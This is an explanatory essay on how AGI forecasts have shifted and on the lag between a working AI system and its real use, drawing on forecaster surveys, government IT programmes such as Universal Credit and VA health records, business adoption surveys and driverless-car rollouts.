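An April 2026 comparison of forecasters who had each given at least two dated AGI forecasts shows a similar pattern beyond these two people. During 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and users of the prediction site Metaculus all moved their dates later, while Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone in the sample who revised their date moved it earlier.

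Average forecasts can change simply because different people answer, and following individuals avoids this problem. But these forecasters used different definitions of AGI, and some changed their own definition between forecasts. The compiler, who was part of the sample, also rounded the forecasts to four points in time and guessed some of the ranges. The directions of the revisions are probably right, but their sizes are unreliable. The compiler also didn't sort the forecasters' reasons for revising their dates.

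One expert, the risk specialist Malcolm Murray, offered an institutional explanation for the later dates forecasters gave in 2025. In the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* (January 2026), he said that many people had pushed their timelines back as they realised how "jagged" AI's performance was, good at some tasks and poor at others. He thought that people were also starting to notice "the enormous inertia in the real world", which would delay complete societal change.

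Jagged performance concerns capability, whereas inertia delays deployment. The article was about Kokotajlo's new dates, but he and Lifland did not give inertia as a reason. It would have been a poor reason to forecast a later date for a milestone that an AI company can reach internally. Murray may have been right about other people, especially those who define AGI to include a transformed economy.

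The LEAP survey provides a partial check, because it repeated a question about AI's impact on society by 2040, which depends on use as well as capability. Panellists gave probabilities for levels on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the question in summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

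| Average expected level by 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Most participants changed their answers little. About 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one. But the most common answer among superforecasters changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century."

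Panellists' expected impact by 2040 rose, when it should have fallen if they had mainly been learning about institutional inertia. Either their new optimism about the technology outweighed any new pessimism about institutions, or they expected institutions to catch up within fourteen years. The result doesn't refute Murray's account of 2025, because answers could have dipped in the winter and recovered by the spring. The published averages also don't show why each panellist's forecast changed.

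### Errors about capability and errors about use

Forecasts whose dates have passed show whether people misjudged capability more than adoption. Todd collected several in October 2026, including his own, which he made as a member of the LEAP panel.

| Question | Who forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
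| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% at end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

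Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of the kind that earns a Millennium Prize was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to such a problem in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027, because he expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights.

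Experts also underestimated progress in programming. Late in 2025, LEAP's median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The forecast was clearly too low, but one reader pointed out that the set contained only fifteen problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. The reader also noted that earlier models had together already solved three of the problems. GPT-5.2 solved five.

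These results suggest that capability surprised people more than adoption did. Todd's FrontierMath forecast was too low by a factor of 2.9, and the forecast for work tasks by a factor of 1.4. He and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would have had no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

The comparison is unfair, though, because the deadlines differ. When Todd joined the panel in August 2025, the adoption question had perhaps four months left and the FrontierMath question more than a year. A 1.4-fold error over four months would grow to 2.9-fold after a year if it kept compounding. It is fairer to compare the errors at the end of 2025, when the FrontierMath score was 40%. Todd presumably expected no more than 32% by then, since that was his forecast for a year later, so he was too low by a factor of at least 1.25. The same reasoning gives a factor of at least 2.3 for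 LiveCodeBench Pro. The FrontierMath error may therefore have been about as large as the adoption error, and the LiveCodeBench Pro error was clearly larger.

The adoption forecast also looks worse when compared with its starting point. LEAP's median expert later forecast 18% of US work hours, about four times the level at the time, which was therefore already above 4%. If Todd's figures refer to the same measure, most forecasters expected almost no growth by the end of 2025 and missed nearly all the growth that occurred.

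*AI 2027* somewhat overestimated the overall pace of progress but underestimated revenue. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that progress was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. Yet the scenario had the biggest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Revenue is an imperfect measure of deployment, because customers can pay for a tool long before they rely on it, but it reflects adoption better than test scores do.

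Some forecasters have overestimated progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses one such group, but expresses doubt that forecasters as a whole should change their views much as a result.

The claim that forecasters misjudge capability more than adoption therefore depends on about three adoption questions: work tasks, revenue, and the lack of a large effect on the economy. The capability questions aren't independent either, because the same few models exceeded the forecasts on all of them. A proper test would be to ask the same people, on the same day, how well AI will do a particular job by a given date and how many organisations will rely on it for that job by then.

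A forecaster can be wrong about a benchmark without being wrong about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI notes that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect human-level AI to arrive late, if she doubts the benchmarks measure what matters.

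## What takes time between a working system and its use in government and large organisations

An organisation that wants to rely on a working system still has to test it on real cases, pay for it, approve it, connect it to existing computers and get people to use it. To forecast a deployment date, it helps to know how long each step takes and whether better technology would shorten it.

Two government programmes provide many of the measurements. Universal Credit is a British benefit that replaced six older ones, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) needed new software to run it. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is replacing its hospitals' health records software with a commercial product. Neither is an AI programme, but an agency adopting AI goes through much the same stages.

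### The eight stages

In the first stage, the system has to work reliably on the organisation's real cases, including the messy ones, and operational managers or safety regulators can stop it if it doesn't. DWP began its rebuilt Universal Credit service in November 2014 with 24 of the simplest claimants and more than 100 people watching for problems. *From disaster to completion* (Timmins, 2026) describes a slow expansion that reached every Jobcentre only at the end of 2018. Better technology shortens this stage because there are fewer faults to fix, but rare errors still take time to find. To be 95% sure that serious errors affect fewer than one claim in 1,000, an agency needs about 3,000 claims in a row without a serious error, which takes 30 weeks at 100 trial claims a week.

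Next, the system has to cost less than the staff time it saves. Its cost includes the time people spend maintaining it and checking its output. Finance officials can block it at this stage. Cheaper technology helps, but whether a system saves money can also depend on policy. The British government announced Universal Credit in 2010, but the Treasury had no direct financial interest in it until 2015, when benefit cuts meant it would cost less than the system it replaced.

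The agency then needs a budget and a contract. Legislators can refuse the money, and losing bidders can challenge the purchase. US federal agencies start preparing a budget about a year and a half before the financial year begins. VA announced in June 2017 that it would buy the health records product that the Defense Department was already installing, and signed the contract in May 2018, according to GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* (2026). Procurement took 11 months even though VA had already chosen the product. Better technology does little to shorten this stage, though experience might help. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommended that agencies collect and apply lessons from their AI purchases.

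Security officials, lawyers, courts and parliaments can all withhold approval. The detailed regulations for Universal Credit took more than two years to write. In January 2013 a supplier's employee told government reviewers that putting the first version online would be "a complete security disaster", and the next month the government cut off development money. Parliament later capped the number of people DWP could move from the old benefits at 10,000, and took about three years to lift the cap. Better software can pass a security review sooner, but it doesn't speed up a parliamentary timetable.

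Connecting a new system to old software and data requires help from the people who run the old systems. The existing records system at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is more than 30 years old, and clinicians had trouble with the quality of the data that VA moved out of it. Old software can make even a small change slow. In April 2020 the UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) began paying an extra £20 a week through Universal Credit, 17 days after the government announced it, but updating the payment systems for older benefits would have taken many months. AI that writes code may shorten this work considerably, though people still have to agree on who is allowed to see which data.

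Managers also have to redesign the work around the system, and they can stall its adoption by keeping the old procedures. This redesign took decades in factories. It may take longer with more capable technology, because managers have more of each job to rethink.

Easy-to-use software shortens training, but staff still need time away from their normal work, which local managers may refuse. In May 2023, GAO told VA to make sure its improved training had worked. As of August 2026, VA had not fully done so.

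Finally, staff and the public have to accept the system. Graham (2026) reported in *VA physicians' and dentists' association urges pause in new health record system* that the association wanted independent safety reviews before any more hospitals switched. The public can also slow a programme by not responding. DWP had assumed that 3% of households on the old benefits would not claim Universal Credit after receiving a notice to move. By December 2023, 21% of households with closed cases had not claimed, according to the National Audit Office's *Progress in implementing Universal Credit* (2024). Reliable technology makes acceptance easier, but people may remember earlier failures.

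*The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) describes a similar sequence for companies' AI projects and argues that few produce a measurable profit because small losses at each of six stages compound. If 60% of projects pass each stage, for example, only about 5% pass all six. This is weak evidence because the rates are illustrative, and anyone can get 5% by choosing suitable ones. Costa also works for a company that sells IT services.

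### Which stages wait for one another

Some stages can run at the same time, so adding up their lengths overstates the lag. Here is an invented schedule for the first agency to use the claims software, which became feasible at the start of 2029:

| Stage | Months | Can start after |
|---|---|---|
| Trial of reliability and cost | 8 | feasibility |
| Budget | 6 | trial |
| Procurement | 8 | budget |
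| Security and legal approval | 7 | procurement |
| Connection to old software and data | 10 | procurement |
| Redesign of the work | 9 | procurement |
| Training | 4 | approval, connection and redesign |

The table has no row for acceptance because staff or the public can object at any time. The stages add up to 52 months, but approval and redesign run alongside the connection work, so the agency starts relying on the software after 36 months, at the start of 2032.

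Suppose better software halves the time for the trial and the connection work. This removes nine months of work but brings deployment forward by only five months, because the agency now has to wait for the redesign. Even if the trial and the connection took no time, the agency would still need 27 months.

### Universal Credit

In 2010 DWP planned to move eight million households to Universal Credit by 2017. The planned completion date then changed repeatedly:

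| Date of plan | Planned completion | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2017 | original plan |
| 2015 | 2019 | the new software was taking longer to build |
| 2016 | March 2022 | benefit changes required software rewrites |
| After the pandemic | March 2025 | the pandemic, after an earlier slip to September 2024 |
| November 2022 | 2028 | the government wanted to save £1 billion |
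| By November 2025 | March 2026 | moving claimants was going smoothly |
| March 2026 | end of summer 2026 | some claimants were hard to reach |

Markson (2026) reported the last extension in *Universal Credit migration deadline extended as transition nears end*. The programme has therefore run about nine years late.

In 2013 the National Audit Office blamed the early trouble on the lack of a detailed view of how Universal Credit was meant to work. It also criticised a "good news" culture that discouraged staff from discussing risks. DWP could not explain to the auditors how it had chosen October 2013 as the launch date. Timmins adds that the department was managing 11 other major projects while cutting its running costs by 26%.

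The delays before 2016 were good evidence that the software wasn't ready, and DWP wrote off or wrote down about £130 million of it. Most of the later delays had other causes, so a forecaster who kept treating each postponement as evidence of software problems would have become increasingly wrong.

Only part of the nine years was deployment lag, because DWP had no working system in 2010. VA's programme is a clearer example of deployment lag because VA bought an existing product.

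### Health records for American veterans

From 2001, VA abandoned three attempts to modernise its records before choosing the Defense Department's product. The Defense Department put the product into its first hospitals in 2017 and completed the rollout in March 2024. VA had planned to take about a decade, finishing around 2028.

VA's first hospital switched in October 2020 and four more sites followed in 2022. Clinicians and patients reported problems with safety and reliability, so VA stopped the roll-out in April 2023. Apart from one centre that it shares with the Defense Department, VA did not resume until 2026. It now hopes to finish about 170 sites by 2031.

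The product probably doesn't explain the whole delay, because another department was using it throughout its hospitals. The comparison is imperfect because each department configured the product differently. GAO found that VA had not prepared staff well enough for the change, had not always involved the right people in configuring the system, and had not arranged an independent test in real use.

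VA switched 13 sites in six months of 2026 and plans 26 more in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *VA Plans 26 EHR Deployments in 2027 as GAO Flags Scheduling Gaps* (2026). That would bring the total to 45, leaving about 125 sites for the next four years, or 31 a year. That pace looks possible if VA can keep speeding up, but auditors still don't have the detailed schedule they need to judge it. They can't check the cost either. Oliverio (2026) reported in *VA raised Oracle’s contract cap to $27B* that VA's latest estimate was $56.5 billion. An independent estimate in 2022 was $49.8 billion.

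### AI in US federal agencies

AI is at an earlier stage in the US government. In the official inventory for 2025, 56 agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI, up from 1,757 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Generative AI, which produces text or images, had grown even faster. Its uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

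These figures count listed uses, most of which aren't deployments in the sense used here. FedScoop reported that most of the 2025 uses were still in pilots or earlier phases, although the number in active operation had also risen. Some of the growth may come from better reporting. NASA's count alone rose from about 18 to 425, which accounts for over a fifth of the total increase.

### Why large IT projects run late

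Universal Credit and the VA's health records are well known partly because they went badly, so they are a poor guide to the typical project. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012) examined 1,355 public-sector IT projects, which lasted 35 months on average. The typical project finished on budget and took 24% longer than planned. However, 18% of projects overran their budgets by more than a quarter, and in this group the median cost overrun was 130% and the median delay was 41%. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) found a similar minority in another sample, where one project in six cost an average of 200% more than planned and took almost 70% longer.

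Buying standard software doesn't remove this risk. About a quarter of the public-sector projects that used standard software had large cost overruns, compared with 18% of those that used bespoke software.

Some projects cost far more than planned. In the larger dataset that Flyvbjerg and colleagues published in 2022, the median project cost what its planners expected, but the mean cost was 1.8 times the expected cost. *Author's clarification* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2023) reports that 1,870 of 4,677 projects went over budget and 495 cost more than double their budgets. Among projects that at least doubled their budgets, the chance of costing more than *x* times the budget was roughly (2 ÷ *x*)^1.3. A project that has already doubled its budget therefore has about a 12% chance of costing more than ten times its budget.

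*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 types of project and found that IT had the heaviest tail of cost overruns. It was the only type with an exponent of 1 or less, which implies that the average overrun is infinite. The earlier exponent of 1.3 implies a finite average, but it also fell below 1 when estimated from only some of the most extreme projects. Either way, an average from past projects is a poor basis for a contingency budget. Delays have a thinner tail than costs, so their average is more useful.

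These figures cover only part of a deployment lag. The researchers compared results with the plan as it stood at the final decision to invest, so the figures exclude the years an agency may spend reaching that decision. They also exclude any time between the project's completion and the day staff start relying on the system.

One reason for overruns is the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take even when similar tasks have usually taken longer. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in 1979. In a 1994 study by Buehler, Griffin and Ross, students predicted they would finish their theses in 34 days on average, but they took 56. People make this mistake because they add up the time for the steps they imagine in their plan, which leaves out the many small problems they can't foresee.

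The remedy is to forecast from a *reference class*, a set of similar past projects. The forecaster finds out how long those projects took compared with their plans, assumes the new project comes from the same distribution, and adjusts only for differences she has good evidence for. Budzier and Flyvbjerg suggest starting with the last ten IT projects that tried to do the same thing.

Planners often object that nothing like their project has been done before. *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) treats this belief as a bias. In the public-sector data, projects whose staff called them unique were three times as likely to have large cost overruns, though some may have been unusual and therefore harder. *The Uniqueness Trap* (Flyvbjerg, 2025) describes a Swedish official who had to estimate the cost of decommissioning nuclear plants, which had rarely been done. The official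 proposed using the cost risk of roads, bridges, tunnels and railways as a minimum, then raising the estimate as the government learned more.

Data from similar past projects can't be used to correct a completion date that nobody meant as a forecast. According to a senior civil servant, officials told Iain Duncan Smith, the minister behind Universal Credit, that it might take eight to ten years, and he replied that "we haven't got eight to 10 years". Duncan Smith insists that the civil service gave him the timetable. Even the officials' longer estimate was at least five years too short.

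### Corn, electric motors and the adoption curve

The date when the first organisation relies on a technology is a poor guide to when most will. The economist Zvi Griliches studied this in 1957 using hybrid corn, which gave American farmers higher yields. In Iowa, hybrids went from about 10% to 90% of corn land in roughly four years in the late 1930s. Alabama's farmers started about a decade later and took about twice as long. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region, and seed companies served the most profitable markets first. Farmers then switched faster where they gained more.

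Griliches fitted an S-shaped *logistic curve* to each region:

share of users at time *t* = K ÷ (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀)))

K is the highest share the technology will reach, t₀ is the date when it reaches half of K, and b sets the speed. Growth is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, fastest in the middle, and slow again when few non-users remain. Going from 10% to 90% of K takes about 4.4 ÷ b years.

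In the invented example, the first of fifty agencies started relying on the claims software in 2032 and the twenty-sixth in 2040. If every agency will eventually use it, b is about 0.5, and the fifth agency would start in 2035 and the forty-fifth in 2044. But a forecaster in 2035 couldn't safely predict the later adoptions, because a curve that will stop at 20% of agencies looks almost the same early on as one that will reach 100%.

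Universal Credit's growth roughly followed an S-curve, though the government decided who had to move to it. The 2018 figure comes from the National Audit Office's *Rolling out Universal Credit* (2018).

| Date | People on Universal Credit |
|---|---|
| February 2014 | under 5,000 |
| December 2015 | 140,000 |
| March 2018 | 815,000 |
| February 2020 | 2.9 million |
| 2020–21 | 6.0 million |
| December 2023 | 6.3 million |

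The jump in 2020 came from people who needed help during the pandemic, and no curve fitted to the earlier figures would have predicted it.

The economic gains from a technology can appear long after organisations adopt it. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described this delay with electricity. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. Electrification had little effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

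Before electrification, factories used one steam engine to drive all their machines through shafts and belts. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else, which saved little. The bigger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, because managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and use cheaper single-storey buildings. Owners whose steam-powered factories still worked had little reason to rebuild them early.

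Redesign can also make productivity look worse at first. Suppose an agency's 100 clerks decide 100,000 claims a year, and ten of them then spend two years designing new procedures instead. The agency now decides 90,000 claims a year with the same staff, so measured productivity falls by 10%, because the statistics include the claims decided but not the improvements to procedures. If the 100 clerks later decide 130,000 claims a year, measured productivity jumps, although the agency made the investment years earlier. The economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call this pattern the "productivity J-curve".

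Lags also vary greatly between technologies. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated that countries had adopted 15 technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. The average was over a century for steam and motor ships but under ten years for the internet. The lag was about four years shorter for a technology invented ten years later than another. These lags start at invention, when a technology may still be too poor or expensive for most uses, so they are longer than lags measured from the feasibility date. But they end when a country begins to adopt the technology, so they exclude the time it takes to spread to most people or firms there.

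### Whether internet software escapes these lags

With earlier technologies, farmers had to wait for local seed and factory owners had to rebuild, but anyone with a browser can try a new AI system on the day it comes out. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that people had taken up AI faster than the personal computer, with at least 700 million using leading systems every week. Comin and Hobijn also found that newer technologies spread faster than older ones.

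Internet delivery also makes later changes much faster. Once an organisation relies on an online system, it can receive an improvement without repeating most of the stages. When the pandemic began, Universal Credit's online system took almost a million claims in a fortnight without crashing.

Universal Credit was itself an online service, but DWP still needed four years to offer its rebuilt version at every Jobcentre. VA bought commercial software and has spent six years getting it into about a ninth of its sites. In both cases, sending the software to a new site was a small part of the work. Using a chatbot every week also isn't necessarily comparable to switching a hospital's patient records to a new system, because the chatbot user needs nobody's approval and can stop tomorrow without penalty.

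Past delays in adopting technology are probably a poor guide to how fast individuals will take up AI, but a better guide for organisations that have to redesign their work. In some industries, new competitors may avoid the delay by designing their work around AI from the start, much as owners of new factories could lay them out for electric motors. A government benefits agency has no such competitors, so claimants can't switch to a faster one.

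### How shocks affect particular stages

In the invented schedule, the effect of a shock depends on which step it hits. A two-month government shutdown during procurement would delay the first agency by two months. A two-month strike by security reviewers would cause no delay, because approval would still finish before the connection work. For the same reason, an emergency order that waived the security review would save no time, but one that cut procurement from eight months to two would save six months. A short delay can also lead to a much longer one, since an agency that misses an annual budget deadline by two weeks may have to wait a year for the next.

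Governments can also overlap stages that they normally complete in sequence, as the US government did when it paid companies to make vaccines before the trials had finished. If the claims agency arranged its budget and contract during the trial, it would save eight months, but it might buy software that then failed.

To pay people quickly during the pandemic, DWP suspended some Universal Credit controls, which increased fraud and error. It also halted development work and moved 10,000 staff to handling claims, so the transfer of people from the old benefits fell further behind.

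A programme can be stopped for financial reasons at almost any stage. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that about half of public-sector IT projects over a four-year period had lost 75% of their budgets on average. In November 2022 the British government postponed moving the last group of claimants to Universal Credit until 2028, although the software was working. The transfer was already behind schedule, but the government chose this further delay to save money, because the group as a whole would have received more under the new benefit.

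## How large the gap is for AI now

Nobody measures the deployment lag for AI directly. Researchers estimate the share of work tasks that AI could do in principle, the share that people have started using it for, and the share of firms or working hours that involve it. These estimates come from different kinds of data, and subtracting one from another doesn't give a lag in years. Driverless cars are easier to follow because each launch and suspension has a date.

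### Tasks AI could speed up and tasks people use it for

In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared what language models could do in each occupation with what people were using Claude to do. In computer and mathematical jobs, language models could do 94% of the tasks, but people were using Claude for only 33%.

The 94% comes from ratings that Eloundou and colleagues made in 2023, using a US database of the tasks in about 800 occupations. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if that would also require extra software, and 0 otherwise. Anthropic averaged the scores, giving more weight to tasks that take up more of a worker's time.

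The 33% comes from Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. A task counts if a language model could in theory speed it up and Anthropic has seen enough work-related use of Claude for it. The task gets full weight if Claude does it automatically and half weight if Claude helps a person do it.

Because of the half weight, a gap can remain even when people use AI for everything it can do. Suppose a benefits clerk splits their time equally between writing letters, writing summaries, checking claims and meeting claimants. A language model could speed up the letters and summaries without extra software (1 each), could check claims with extra software (0.5), and could not help with meeting claimants (0). The theoretical score is 2.5 ÷ 4, or 63%. If clerks everywhere use Claude as an assistant for the first three tasks, each counts as 0.5, so the observed score is 1.5 ÷ 4, or 38%, which leaves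 a gap of 25 points.

Relying on one company's records causes other problems. Work that people do with ChatGPT or Gemini doesn't count, which makes the observed share too low. Claude is also especially popular with programmers, so comparisons between occupations partly reflect who Anthropic's customers are. Computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75%, while 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had none. On the other hand, the observed share may be too high because a task counts as covered once Claude's records contain enough examples of it, even if most people in the occupation still do it by hand.

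The theoretical ratings have errors in both directions too. They reflect the language models of early 2023, so they miss tasks that have become possible since. But a model that could double a worker's speed in theory may still make too many mistakes or cost too much, so a high score doesn't mean the feasibility date has passed. Anthropic gives the example of authorising drug refills, which the raters scored 1, though it had not seen anyone use Claude for this. Anthropic suggests that model limitations, legal constraints, software requirements and the need for human checks could all keep use below the theoretical level.

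Dates would be more useful to a forecaster than percentages. If the raters were right about a task in early 2023 and nobody was using AI for it in March 2026, the lag is at least three years and still growing. It is a censored observation, like the lags of the agencies that were still waiting after four years. If the raters were wrong, there is no lag yet.

### Work that is worth automating

Cost can explain why a firm doesn't use a system that works. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, studied this for computer vision, software that interprets images. One of their examples is a small bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year, who spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. Software that did all the checking would save about $14,000 a year, much less than the bakery would have to pay to develop and maintain it. Across the US economy, they estimated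 that only 23% of the wages businesses paid for vision tasks went to work that would be cheaper to automate.

On these figures the bakery isn't slow to adopt. At that cost, the feasibility date for its task had not arrived.

The 23% estimate is now mainly of historical interest. Much of the cost came from collecting images and paying engineers to adapt a model to one task. General models that accept photographs can now do many simple checks without that work, and their suppliers spread the development cost over millions of customers. Svanberg and colleagues expected selling AI as a service to speed up adoption in this way. The share worth automating is probably higher today, though a firm still has to pay for cameras, connections to its other software and someone to deal with the errors.

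### How many businesses use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In the survey covering 19 October to 1 November 2026, 25.0% said they had, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the official figures by the consultant Kent Applied. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives the figures up to late 2025.

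| Period | What the survey asked about | Share of businesses |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| Late 2025 | AI in producing goods or services | about 10% |
| 3–16 November 2025 | AI in any business function | 17.3% |
| 21 September–4 October 2026 | AI in any business function | 24.6% |
| 19 October–1 November 2026 | "Super Intelligence", formerly called AI, in any business function | 25.0% |

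The broader question wording introduced in November 2025 immediately added about 7 points, nearly as much as all of the next year's growth. The later wording change had no obvious effect on the answers. It came from an executive order about the government's name for AI, as Willison (2026) explained in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

Willison also recalled a chart from September 2025 in which AI use at the largest firms seemed to be falling, from about 14% to 12%. By October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI. Most of the increase comes from the survey question being broadened, but use at these firms also rose by about 10 points after February, when the wording stayed the same. A forecaster who moved her adoption dates later because of the dip would have been reacting to noise.

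In the Census survey, a firm where one manager used a chatbot once in the past two weeks counts the same as a hospital that relies on AI in every ward. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. A question about the past two weeks can't show whether a firm would struggle without AI, so 25% is an upper estimate of the share that has reached deployment.

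The results of surveys from around the end of 2025 depend heavily on what researchers count. The first two figures below come from the Census paper, and the third comes from Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. Todd checked his forecast for the LEAP panel against the last figure.

| Around the end of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| US firms that had used AI in the past two weeks | 18% |
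| US employment at those firms | 32% |
| US workers using generative AI for work | 41% |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 5.7% |

The second figure is higher than the first because large firms are more likely to use AI. The third may be higher still because some staff use AI that their employer hasn't formally adopted, which the Census paper also found. The last is far lower because most people who use AI use it for only a small part of their work. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but their average use was 1.5 hours a week, or less than 4% of a 40-hour week. They reported that 69% of their firms used AI, and nine in ten had seen no effect on jobs or productivity over the previous three years.

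For most planning purposes, the share of tasks or hours that involve AI is the best of these figures, because it rises as firms move from trying AI to depending on it. The share of firms using AI will stop being informative once nearly every firm has someone who uses a chatbot. Firms' recent forecasts of their own AI use have been close to what happened. TechInformed reported that in late 2025 over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and that just over 21% were.

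### Expected and measured benefits

Organisations that do adopt AI may not get the benefit they paid for. Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, reviewed trials and independent tests in software and medicine, and compared what people had expected with what researchers measured. These are the strongest comparisons:

| System | Expected | Measured |
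|---|---|---|
| Coding tools, for experienced programmers working on their own projects | 24% less time | 19% more time |
| DAX Copilot, which drafts doctors' notes | 5 minutes saved per appointment | no significant effect in a randomised trial; 46 seconds saved in another study |
| Epic's model for detecting sepsis | accuracy of 0.76–0.83 | accuracy of 0.63 |

The first row comes from a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 programmers and 246 real tasks. Even after finishing the tasks, the programmers wrongly estimated that AI had saved them 20% of their time. They had spent much of their time reviewing and correcting the AI's code.

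The medical note-takers are harder to judge. Microsoft's five-minute figure covered the whole appointment, while the trials measured only the time doctors spent on notes. In the randomised trial of 238 physicians, a rival product, Nabla, reduced note-writing time by 9.5% on average, but doctors used the tools in only about a third of visits. If Nabla had no effect on the other visits, it saved nearly 30% of the time on the notes it drafted. In that case, the result was disappointing mostly because doctors used the tools too little, and a hospital could save much more time with the same product. However, in the study that found a 46-second saving with DAX, doctors spent more time on records after hours, so some of the work may only have moved to the evening.

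The sepsis comparison is the cleanest because both figures measure the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a patient with sepsis than to one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but researchers outside the company checked 38,455 hospital stays at one health system and got 0.63. At a threshold that a hospital might use for alerts, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. The review also compares IBM's claim that its Watson system agreed with cancer specialists in up to 96% of cases with a Korean study that found 49%. That comparison is weak because the first figure is for lung cancer and the second is for colon cancer.

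Lobentanzer concludes that people systematically expect too much, but the review includes a counterexample. In a trial of GitHub Copilot, programmers finished a small standard task 56% faster but estimated the gain at about 35%. The tool did well on a self-contained task but badly in large projects that the programmers already knew thoroughly.

Newer models have probably changed the programming result. METR's first trial, which used early-2025 tools, found a slowdown, but its later study found a modest speed-up. For doctors' notes, better models should reduce the time spent on corrections, but they won't help doctors who never open the software. The sepsis model and Watson are older than today's language models and don't carry out tasks on their own, so they are poor evidence about the AI agents of 2026. They do show why a buyer should want an independent test.

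If a programmer needs longer to check and correct the AI's work than to do it herself, the task isn't yet feasible at the required quality and cost, however the raters scored it. Some of the gap between 94% and 33% in Anthropic's comparison is therefore a shortfall in the technology, but the published figures don't measure how much.

### Driverless cars from promise to service

In September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people could use self-driving cars within five years. General Motors (GM) planned to launch a robotaxi service in 2019 through Cruise, its driverless-car company. In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road by 2020.

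All three dates passed without such a service. Waymo, which began as Google's project in 2009, opened its driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then in San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. These dates come from *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

The early delays were mostly technical. Brin was speaking at the signing of a California law that allowed self-driving cars on the state's roads, so developers had permission to test years before their cars could drive without a human. Cost matters much more to a company that wants to run thousands of cars at a profit than it did while rich parent companies were paying for research.

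In October 2023, regulatory permission became the immediate constraint on Cruise's driverless cars. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The failure was technical, because the car's software had misjudged the collision. But California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and Cruise could fix the software faster than it could regain the regulator's trust.

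In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. It did not blame the accident, but a year without normal commercial service probably added to the cost of expanding.

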